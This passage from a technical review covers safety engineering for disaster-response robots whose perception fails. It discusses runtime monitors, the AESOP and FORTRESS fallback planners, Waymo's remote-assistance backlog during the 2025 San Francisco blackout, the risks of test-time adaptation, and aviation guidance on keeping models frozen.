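The method needs at least 10 recorded failures to produce a useful monitor with an overall risk of 10%, and at least 100 for a risk of 1%. These must be real perception failures with known true positions, which a fire agency would struggle to collect. The shift term is zero only if the team made the recordings under the same mix of conditions, and with the same control method, as the new mission.

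Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, with a monitor that detected failures perfectly. In one scenario, the drone was landing by camera when its position estimates became random. The planner aborted the landing and flew the drone away, while a drone whose controller assumed reliable perception crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The planner kept the near side within reach, slowed the drone down, and continued only when the drone could reach the far side. When a controller looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

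A larger test used an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane flight simulator. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading on the runway. In the 20 runs shown where rain began after 20 seconds, the unprotected aircraft left the runway every time. The monitor raised an alarm when an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded a threshold set from 100 recorded runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

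With the overall risk set at 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the 900 test runs. More than 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended off the runway. This is strong evidence that the parts work together in simulation. But the calibration runs included the same types of weather as the test runs, and stopping on a runway is a much safer fallback than most robots will have near a fire.

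The design also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. If a monitor running at 30 frames a second had a 5% chance of flagging each familiar frame, independently of the others, the first false alarm would come after about two-thirds of a second on average and end the mission. A drone that will meet patches of harmless haze needs either a very reliable alarm or a way to dismiss false alarms.

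### A fast alarm and a slower decision

AESOP, the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), adds a second stage that can dismiss an alarm. It addresses hazards that a robot may perceive correctly but not understand. For example, a drone may know exactly where its landing pad is but have no rule against landing there when the pad is covered in burning debris.

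In the fast stage, an object detector describes the scene in words, such as "a drill on the ground". A small language model converts the description into a list of numbers and compares it with descriptions from earlier safe flights. The fast stage raises an alarm if even the most similar earlier descriptions are too different from the new one. The object detector and language model together take about 53 milliseconds on the drone's computer.

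An alarm starts a larger language model, which reads the scene description and chooses between continuing and one of several prepared recovery actions. This takes seconds, so the controller has to keep every recovery area offered to the model within reach until the answer arrives. It plans a path to each area and makes all of these paths identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest expected delay. The robot follows the shared part as soon as the alarm sounds, which usually makes it slow down.

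Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other controllers in 500 simulated drone flights:

| Controller | Flights that reached the chosen recovery area |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the language model answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The controller in the middle row is a version of the 2023 design. The original switches to its fallback immediately after an alarm, but this version had to carry on until the language model answered, so the comparison does not show that the original fails 77% of the time. It does show that keeping a recovery plan helps little if the robot flies past the point where the plan works.

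The 100% measures how often the drone reached the area the language model had chosen, not how often the choice was right. If the language model classifies a dangerous event as harmless, planning cannot correct the error. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step, and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, recognised 52% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 46% of the harmless ones.

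The simulation also assumed that an answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, a figure from another group's work. When the team measured delays over a network, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, both with step-by-step reasoning. The simulated drone planned only 4 seconds ahead, so an average answer from GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, would have come long after the plan ended. Newer models may be faster, but a damaged mobile network can still delay or block the answer. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time.

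The team also flew a real drone over a cluttered floor, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model. The drone was meant to land on a red box. It diverted to a blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These tests show that the system can run on a real aircraft, but there were too few to give a useful failure rate.

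The fast stage performed well on written descriptions. In the air-taxi test, its best version was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. Comparing images directly was less reliable in new places. On simulated driving scenes, a detector using the image model CLIP raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes when its stored examples included the same routes. Without those routes, the rate rose to 57%. A fire drone is nearly always somewhere new, so such a detector might trigger the language model most of the time.

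### Preparing landing places in advance

Engineers choose AESOP's recovery areas, but they cannot mark every safe roof in a city before a flood. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for recovery areas during the flight. It does the slow computation while conditions are normal and stores the results for an emergency.

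During preparation, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". It returns positions in the image, which the software converts into map coordinates using a depth camera. A language model also lists broad types of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

FORTRESS decides whether a place is dangerous by converting a description of the nearby objects into numbers and measuring how close the description is to each danger on the list. It sets the threshold for each danger using descriptions of scenes the robot has handled safely. This method lets the system judge combinations of objects. In a test with a four-legged robot on a building site, it accepted a person and a ladder separately but classed a person standing on a ladder as a possible injury.

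False warnings can add up across the list. If each of ten thresholds flagged 5% of safe scenes, the system could flag up to half of them. The measured rates were much lower. On the four-legged robot's data, the best of three text models in the main comparison recognised 82% of dangerous scenes and flagged 2% of safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, asked directly about each scene, recognised all the dangerous ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones.

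The choice of text model had a large effect. One OpenAI model recognised 83% of dangerous scenes in an artificial driving test but only 51% in the building-site data, so an agency could not safely choose a model based on results from another setting.

When an alarm arrives, FORTRESS loads the stored landing places and searches for a path to one of them. It tries to make the most dangerous point on the path as safe as possible, and accepts the path only if no point crosses a danger threshold. If it finds no such path, it tries another landing place or another type of fallback.

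Ganai and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where people, fire engines and traffic cones occupied some of the roofs. FORTRESS produced a safe plan in more than 90% of cases, and failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP kept 2 metres from every object, whatever it was, so it chose places close to fire engines or a rooftop party. Another planner, based on a system called Safe-Lang, kept 4 metres from everything and often found no path at all. The team adapted both systems to a task neither was built for, so the comparison mainly shows the value of treating a person differently from a box.

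The team also flew a real drone among several buildings. One roof was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape, and one was a car park with two vehicles. The drone avoided these and landed on a roof garden. Motion-capture cameras around the test area gave the drone its position, so the demonstration did not test whether it could find its way through smoke.

On the drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, only a danger check (0.011 seconds) and path planning (1.28 seconds) remained. The table shows how far a drone would travel before stopping if it kept flying at 10 m/s during each delay and then braked at 4 m/s².

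| Cause of the delay | Delay | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, danger check and planning | 1.29 s | 25.4 m |
| AESOP, with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.10 s | 43.5 m |
| AESOP, with GPT-4 | 18.88 s | 201.3 m |

Neither system has to keep flying at full speed. A drone that starts braking half a second after the alarm stops within 17.5 metres and, if it is safe to hover there, can wait for a slow answer. Preparation matters most when hovering is unsafe, because the drone then needs somewhere to go immediately.

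Stored landing places can go out of date, since a roof that was clear when the drone photographed it may be burning a few minutes later. In the simulated city, FORTRESS repeatedly checked the scene during the approach and replanned if necessary, which works if the drone can still see the roof. The fixed safety distances are also a weakness near a fire. A 4-metre margin may suit a parked fire engine, but flames, smoke and embers spread with the wind. Ganai and colleagues list wind, moving obstacles and adjustable safety distances as subjects for future work.

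### Events outside the design

All of these systems choose from types of response that engineers described beforehand. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events Outside of Agent Design Scope*, consider events for which an agent may have no suitable model or rule. They require the agent to recognise such an event quickly and reliably, and to find a reasonable response even when it lacks the knowledge or time to compare its options properly.

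One proposal is to give the agent general ways of appraising a situation, inspired by human cognition, and the ability to reason about its own reasoning. For example, a drone might not know what is falling towards it, but it could still judge that the event is sudden and threatens the flight, and that it can move aside. It could then act before identifying the object. The proposal also includes speed as a separate requirement, because a better decision may be useless if it comes too late. It is an outline for future systems and has much less experimental support than the controllers described above.

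General appraisals still need some sign that something is wrong. **Even a fallback that works as designed cannot protect a robot from a hazard that the fallback's own sensors miss.** Suppose smoke blinds a drone's camera, and the drone retreats using satellite navigation and a height sensor. Neither will detect a power line that crosses the route but is missing from the drone's map. Similarly, a ground vehicle reversing along its own tracks may back into a hole where tree roots have burned away under the ash.

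AESOP and FORTRESS can both fail when the alarm and the response rely on the same object detector. If the detector misses a cable on a roof, the fast check raises no alarm and the path planner treats the space as empty.

Sensor failures also weaken the 2023 guarantee, because it assumes the basic measurements are always accurate. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of perception failures, and smoke or heat disturbs the fallback's sensors in another 5%. Up to 15% of failures could then go unprotected, even though the monitor meets its 10% target. Engineers can reduce the extra 5% by using sensors that fail for different reasons and by testing the fallback in the same smoke and heat that disable the camera.

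## Handing decisions to people when many robots need help at once

A robot that hands a decision to a person needs a working link, a free operator, enough context for the operator to judge, and time to use the answer. The times have to fit together:

sending the request + waiting for an operator + judging + acting on the answer < time before harm

The ground vehicle on the forest track could wait at most 100 seconds before turning back. If sending a picture takes 10 seconds and the operator needs a minute to understand it, the request can wait in the queue for only 30 seconds.

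An operator who answers for fifty drones lacks context that is easy to overlook. They see each scene for the first time and may have only the same smoky picture that confused the classifier, whereas someone who had watched that one drone for an hour would know which way the smoke had been moving.

### What an emergency does to operators

In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University divides robot use into normal, novel and emergency conditions. In novel use, at least one of five things differs from normal: the robot, its mission, the place where it works, its operators, or the place where they work. In an emergency, the operators also have less capacity than usual because they are short of sleep and worried about the consequences of a mistake.

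An operator has to attend to the task, interpret an unfamiliar camera view and coordinate with others. Errors become more likely as these demands approach the operator's capacity, and a disaster can increase the demands while reducing that capacity.

At the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators flew a drone they knew, but the mission and the place were new to them. They were also jet-lagged, wore protective clothing and had to deal with a major secondary earthquake, according to Murphy's talk *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*.

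Murphy's team had similar difficulties at the Kilauea volcano in 2018. One pilot made a first flight at night with a new thermal sensor, on an aircraft the pilot had not flown for over a month, near power lines that were hard to see. Three days later, a drone on an automatic survey hovered instead of climbing to its working altitude. The pilot eventually found an old altitude limit that nobody had reset. Murphy attributes the second problem to lack of sleep. This is plausible, but it rests on the team's own observations, with no rested crew for comparison.

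These teams had plenty of people for each aircraft. At Hurricane Michael later that year, 11 pilots worked in six squads, and two drones still nearly collided after one squad mapped an area that overlapped its neighbour's. Driverless taxi companies have many more vehicles than remote staff, so they provide better evidence of what happens when a whole fleet needs help.

### The San Francisco blackout

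On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were on the roads as ordinary traffic, not as response robots, and no fire or flood damage made their camera images hard to interpret.

Waymo's software treats a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. The worker gives advice but does not drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

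The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo filed one (Waymo, 2026), and the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and Waymo cars cross them with few problems |
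| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a crew on its way to another fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
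| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. This created a second queue, made up of people who knew which cars were blocking emergency crews. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that the mayor bypassed this queue by texting Waymo's chief executive.

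### Counting cars, stops and crossings

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, by the company's count. Its filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, so the average was about 1.9 stops per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

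Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion. A car that waited ten minutes before crossing may also count as both a stop and a successful crossing.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, including some cars parked out of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, while the city documented at least four.

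City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city considers these counts too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

The company's figures and the city's are compatible, because cars can handle thousands of junctions correctly while a few of them block an ambulance. The missing information is how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

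Accounts of the cause differ. Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* still gives that explanation. Waymo blames a backlog of requests. A high share of the cars later drove on, which fits slow answers better than a lost connection, though some cars may have lost theirs for a while. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner.

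Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 per assistant. That is enough assistants as long as few cars need help at once.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose 200 robots share ten operators, and each request takes an operator two minutes.

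| | Ordinary day | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Time between requests from one robot | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Requests per hour from all 200 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Requests the operators can answer per hour | 300 | 300 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 900 an hour |

On an ordinary day, a request has only about a 1 in 400 chance of arriving when all ten operators are busy, according to the standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently. Months of normal service would give the company almost no warning that many robots could need help at once.

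In the emergency, the backlog reaches 150 requests after ten minutes, so a new request waits half an hour. This calculation applies to robots that keep working while they wait, such as drones that photograph a hillside and send back doubtful images.

A robot that stops until it gets an answer sends no further requests, so the backlog levels off, but only once most of the fleet has stopped. The operators can handle 300 requests an hour, and 50 moving robots produce that many. Of the other 150 robots, 10 are being helped by an operator and 140 are waiting in the queue. Each stop lasts half an hour on average.

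**Correlated alarms** cause the sudden change. Suppose each of the 200 robots needs help 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, about two robots need help at any moment, and more than ten almost never do. If they all need help because smoke covers the whole area 1% of the time, the average is still two, but the actual number is 200 during the smoke and zero otherwise. Testing robots one at a time would give the same 1% in both cases.

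Robots in a fleet are prone to needing help at the same time because they usually run the same model with the same alarm threshold, so an image that triggers an alarm on one drone will probably trigger it on the others. A fleet can also cope for hours before a backlog appears, as in the blackout, when Waymo's cars had been crossing dark signals since about noon.

### Designing for simultaneous requests

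Hiring enough people for the worst hour is expensive. The 200 robots would need 40 operators just to keep up with 1,200 requests an hour, and 30 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Engineers can also reduce the number of requests and the harm caused by waiting.

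**A limit on active robots** keeps demand within the operators' capacity. If each of N robots might send r requests an hour in the worst foreseeable conditions, and each of c operators can answer m an hour, the agency needs

N · r ≤ c · m

With r = 6, c = 10 and m = 30, N can be at most 50, and somewhat fewer in practice because requests arrive unevenly. An agency could operate 200 robots on a normal day if it withdrew most of them at the first sign of a surge. Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which could help operators decide sooner to withdraw vehicles.

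The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes poor systems for sorting and assigning requests as an industry-wide problem, and notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. In the example above, a robot at the back of the queue waits 28 minutes. If ten robots are blocking emergency crews and the system puts them first, operators can answer them all within about four minutes. To do this, the system has to detect which robots are blocking the crews.

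**A safe place to wait** makes a slow answer less harmful. A car could send its request before it enters a junction and pull over if no answer arrives. Engineers call the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for a minimum standard for this state, because a car that pauses in a traffic lane may still be a hazard. The waiting place also has to stay safe for as long as the queue might last, since a lay-by on a fire road may be safe for two minutes but not for thirty.

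**Local authority to move a robot** is useful when the robot is waiting in someone's way. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a driverless car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's microphone, and the company can release the car for them to drive. Each step takes time, and the last two need a working connection and someone free at the company. A response robot could instead have a switch that lets a crew push it aside or drive it slowly without contacting anyone. Strangers could misuse the switch, so designers might restrict what it allows or require a key.

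California has since made the existing channels faster. A state law requires driverless car companies to keep a dedicated emergency phone line from July 2026 and to fit each car with a two-way voice device, according to the California Legislature. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency zone electronically, but an order does not guarantee that a car can or will leave. During the blackout, a Waymo car was still blocking a street 21 minutes after the city's first message to avoid the area.

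San Francisco has asked the CPUC to go further and require emergency plans that companies test in exercises with the city and update as their fleets grow. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, deals instead with matters such as exemptions, permits and airports. The CPUC had approved paid driverless rides across 18 counties in August (Electrek, 2026). Adding vehicles can produce a larger surge of requests for help unless staffing and procedures grow with the fleet.

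**A default for lost links** sets what the robot does when it can't get an answer. Poor connections are common in disasters, as the hurricane team found at Dekle Beach. In a simple design, the robot starts a timer with each request and carries out a prepared fallback if no answer arrives before it runs out. The robot then doesn't need to detect whether the link has failed or the operators are busy. Engineers should set the timer by how long the robot can safely wait, which may be much shorter than the usual answer time.

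The default action can cause a new jam if every robot follows it at once. Two hundred drones returning to one landing field would get in each other's way and might run out of battery while waiting to land. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Drones that lose their links cannot receive such instructions, so they need to be assigned different landing places or return times before take-off.

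### Acting on the rule without asking

Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark signals, so the company's main remedy was to let them follow it without asking for confirmation. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, a Waymo manager told the city in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One person's decision about a region can therefore replace hundreds of separate confirmations.

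Under the abstention rule, a robot should ask people about fewer cases as the queue grows, because each answer takes longer. The case for asking less is strong when people nearly always confirm what the robot was about to do. Waymo's cars did the opposite, sending the most requests when answers took longest.

The loss of safety depends on how often the remote workers would have told a car not to proceed, and Waymo's answers about the blackout do not include that figure. If it were 1 in 1,000, crossing 7,000 signals without checks would mean about seven mistakes. Those mistakes could be serious because a car that wrongly enters a junction may hit someone. Waiting mostly causes delay, though that can also be fatal if the car is blocking an ambulance.

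A fleet-wide rule can also be wrong for every robot at once. A car might misread a working signal as dark because of glare, and a blackout warning for the area would make that error more plausible.

Later events on California's freeways show the risk of cars continuing to drive where they should not. In November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three cars had driven into one closure on US Route 101 within about a week of the order. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The department did not attribute these incidents to the blackout update, so they are evidence of the general risk and not of a fault in that update.

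A robot's decision to act without asking is easier to justify when something other than its own perception confirms that the rule applies, as a utility company's outage map can confirm a blackout. It is also easier to justify when the action is easy to reverse. A fire agency could let its drones leave thick smoke without approval but require a person to approve a water drop. If nobody answered in time, the drone would not drop the water, even though the delay might let the fire spread.

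## Keeping the model fixed during a mission and testing it between missions

The safeguards described so far assume that the model stays fixed during a mission. Some researchers instead let the model change as it works. A drone that keeps asking operators about the same kind of smoke could, in principle, learn to handle it during the flight. Such changes can recover lost accuracy, but engineers will not have tested the changed model.

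### Learning without correct answers

**Test-time adaptation** changes a model's parameters during operation, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Without correct labels, the software needs something else to optimise. A common choice is entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0.90 when the probabilities are 0.60 for person, 0.30 for vehicle and 0.10 for background, and it falls to 0.39 when they are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. After each batch of images, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average entropy, which makes the predictions more confident.

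The best-known version comes from Dequan Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It leaves most of the network alone and adjusts only its normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value z:

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

An ordinary network normalizes its features with the average μ and standard deviation σ from its training images. Tent recalculates both from the current batch, then adjusts the scale γ and shift β to lower the entropy of the network's predictions.

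Suppose one internal value rises when an image contains a person. On clear images it averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and a person raises it to 8, which is 2 standard deviations above average. In haze it averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person raises it only to 7. If the system still uses the average and standard deviation from clear images, the person in haze is only 1.5 standard deviations above average. If it uses those from hazy images, the result is 2 again, the same value the later layers received for a person in training.

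Tent cut a standard network's error rate from about 60% to 44% on photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. These photographs suit the method because they show familiar objects in random order. This kind of adaptation cannot help the network recognize a new class, since changing γ and β does not add a label to the network's list.

### How adaptation can go wrong

Lowering the entropy H changes each label's score in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H), where p_k is the label's probability. For the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, this gives +0.23 for person, −0.09 for vehicle and −0.14 for background. The changes are the same if the object is a vehicle, so the software raises the probability of the wrong label, and it may do so again on the next hundred frames of the same vehicle.

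Similar frames also distort the normalisation. Suppose an internal value responds to smoke, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images. Using those training statistics, a smoky frame that raises the value to 6 is rescaled to 5. If the model uses batch statistics instead and every frame in the batch shows the same smoke, the batch average is also about 6, and the rescaled value falls to about 0. The later layers then receive the value for an ordinary scene. A drone circling one hillside produces batches of similar frames for most of its flight.

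In the worst case, the classifier gives every image the same label with full confidence. The objective doesn't prevent this, because it brings the entropy to zero, the lowest possible value. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed such collapses in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They found that adaptation can fail to help, or do harm, when a stream mixes several kinds of shift, when batches are small, or when some classes dominate for a while. A robot in a disaster could easily meet all three conditions.

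*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose defects kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that did not adapt. Resetting an adapting model to its original parameters at regular intervals worked as well as the more elaborate methods or better. The experiments used artificial defects on everyday photographs, and newer methods may last longer, but improvement in the first few minutes is weak evidence that a method will still help after fifty minutes.

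Adapting the model during a mission can also make its monitors unreliable. If a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below 0.9, entropy minimisation raises its confidence, so it answers more often whether or not it has become more accurate. Any threshold that engineers calibrated on the original model's scores is no longer valid once the parameters change.

Some proposed systems learn from selected examples instead of from every frame. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "learn-online" method that updates a network during deployment with a small library of images from where it operates. In tests on satellite photographs and radar images, tens or hundreds of collected samples were enough to greatly improve detection of unfamiliar inputs that closely resembled known classes.

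This is an advantage over a fixed model, which cannot improve until the next release. But Inkawhich and colleagues also found that the rule for adding and removing samples and the size of each update were both critical. On a search flight, a rule that stored an ash-covered casualty as an example of irrelevant debris could train the network to reject other casualties.

A safer compromise is to let a second copy of the model adapt during the flight without controlling the robot. Engineers can compare the two models after landing and keep the changes that helped. The robot does not benefit from the second copy during that flight, and the extra computation may slow its detector, as the novelty detector did on the Duckietown robot.

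### What aviation guidance covers

Aviation authorities have so far written their detailed guidance for fixed models. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) covers models "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". It leaves systems that keep learning in operation without an agreed method of approval, but does not ban them.

The paper limits how much can depend on even a frozen model. EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components trained on labelled data at aviation's two highest assurance levels, which apply where errors could have the worst consequences. It will accept components trained without labels only at a low level. Test-time adaptation learns without labels and during operation, so it faces the obstacles to both.

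EASA issued its first formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA expects to extend it later to reinforcement learning and generative models, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. According to its announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

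Reinforcement learning is a method of training by trial and error, and it doesn't necessarily involve learning in flight. Engineers can train a controller in a simulator and freeze it before take-off. The announcement does not mention online learning, so it gives no reason to think that the 2024 exclusion has ended.

Industry is taking the same approach. The forthcoming standard ED-324/ARP6983 will initially focus on offline supervised learning, according to *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) reports that a draft went out for open consultation in 2025.

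The draft standard divides development into two stages. Engineers first train and verify a model, then build a version for the aircraft's hardware and check that it performs the same calculations. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the model description passed to the second stage omits the learning rate and loss function because the aircraft does not need them. If the model's parameters changed in flight, the aircraft would be running a model that neither stage had checked.

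The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in its AI roadmap that a system that keeps learning "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA also recommends using small uncrewed aircraft to gain early experience with AI, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

These documents do not determine what a public fire service may do, because its drones may count as state aircraft. De Cacqueray and colleagues note that state aircraft fall outside EASA's rules. But the reasons for freezing a model are technical, so they apply to those drones too.

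### Fixed parameters with a changing memory

A large model can behave differently during a mission even if its parameters never change. Its output depends on the current input x, the fixed parameters θ and whatever the system has stored in its prompt or memory m:

output = f(x, m; θ)

Test-time adaptation changes θ, and adding notes, examples or earlier answers to the prompt changes m. In both cases, the same image can get a different label at the end of the flight than at the start.

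AESOP's image-based detector raised far more false alarms when its stored examples did not include the routes being driven, even though the network's parameters were the same.

A novelty monitor that adds images to its collection during the flight can also miss gradual changes it should detect. Suppose it measures the distance from each new image to the nearest stored one and raises an alarm above 1.0. Smoke thickens steadily, moving the images 0.4 further from the original collection every minute. With a fixed collection, the distance reaches 1.2 in the third minute and triggers an alarm. If the monitor adds each image it accepts, every new image is only 0.4 from the last one. After ten minutes, the images are 4.0 from the collection engineers approved, and the monitor has not raised an alarm.

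Written notes can also preserve errors long after the images that caused them are gone. If a vision-language model wrongly records "north slope searched, nobody found", it may treat that note as fact when it later plans the search.

Conventional tracking software already stores where an object was in earlier frames, and engineers can test it because its memory consists of a few numbers with known limits. Memory written as free text is much harder to test thoroughly. Twenty possible notes, each either present or absent, allow more than a million combinations, before counting different wordings or orders.

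Engineers can reasonably treat the whole system as fixed only if its memory has strict limits, starts each mission in the same state, and has been tested on full-length missions. Otherwise, they should treat it as a system that learns in the field. Aviation guidance offers little help here, since EASA's Issue 02 leaves large language models for later work.

### Updating between missions

When the model stays fixed during a mission, the team updates it between missions. Before each release, the team records what happened, labels the images, retrains the model and tests it again.

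**Recording** should cover more than alarms. Hodge and colleagues want systems to log any evidence in operation that would invalidate the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. But the monitor raises no alarm when it misses a novel frame. In the earlier example of 100,000 frames with 100 novel ones, 30 of the novel frames were among the 94,935 that the monitor did not flag. A random check of 1,000 unflagged frames would find 0.3 novel ones on average. The team will learn more from ground crews' reports of where they found people or damage, because it can then look up what the drone recorded there.

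Labelling determines what the next model can learn. Annotators may be unable to tell what a smoky frame shows, so some labels have to come from another sensor, a later image or an inspection on the ground. The team also has to decide whether an unfamiliar object needs a new label. If annotators label burning peat as "bare ground" because the form has no better option, retraining will reinforce the mistake.

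Retraining on more images can make a model worse. Adding the FLAME 2 images, for example, made a fire classifier less accurate on new burns. A model can also lose accuracy on old conditions while it learns new ones. The team should therefore test each new version on both old and new conditions, and recalculate every alarm threshold, since retraining changes the scores.

**Retesting** needs testers who did not help train the model and images that were not used to train it. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, independent testers check the model before deployment. If it fails, the developers go back to collect more data or revise the requirements.

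A test set becomes less reliable the more a team uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions of a classifier are all right 80% of the time, and the team tests each on 100 independent images. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average by chance. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the team still needs to test the chosen version on images it has not used to choose between versions.

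At **release**, the team should give the model a version number, state its operating limits and keep the previous version in case they need to revert to it. Monitoring then starts again. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

This cycle can be quick when the stakes are low. A team that maps damage from recorded images could retrain overnight and have people check the output the next day. For a drone that steers by its detector, even an urgent update should pass the full set of tests, because a faulty one could affect the whole fleet at once.

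### Leaving out a whole disaster

The choice of test images matters as much as their number. A random split of video frames, like the one used for WIT-UAS, puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. If a team records one frame a second and randomly assigns 20% of the frames to testing, 96% of the test frames (1 − 0.2²) have a training frame recorded one second before or after them.

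Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping whole groups of images out of training:

| Kept out of training | What the test may still share with training | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Flight, weather, objects and camera | Performance on more frames from the same flights |
| Whole flights | Terrain, vehicles and crews | Performance on another flight over the same fire |
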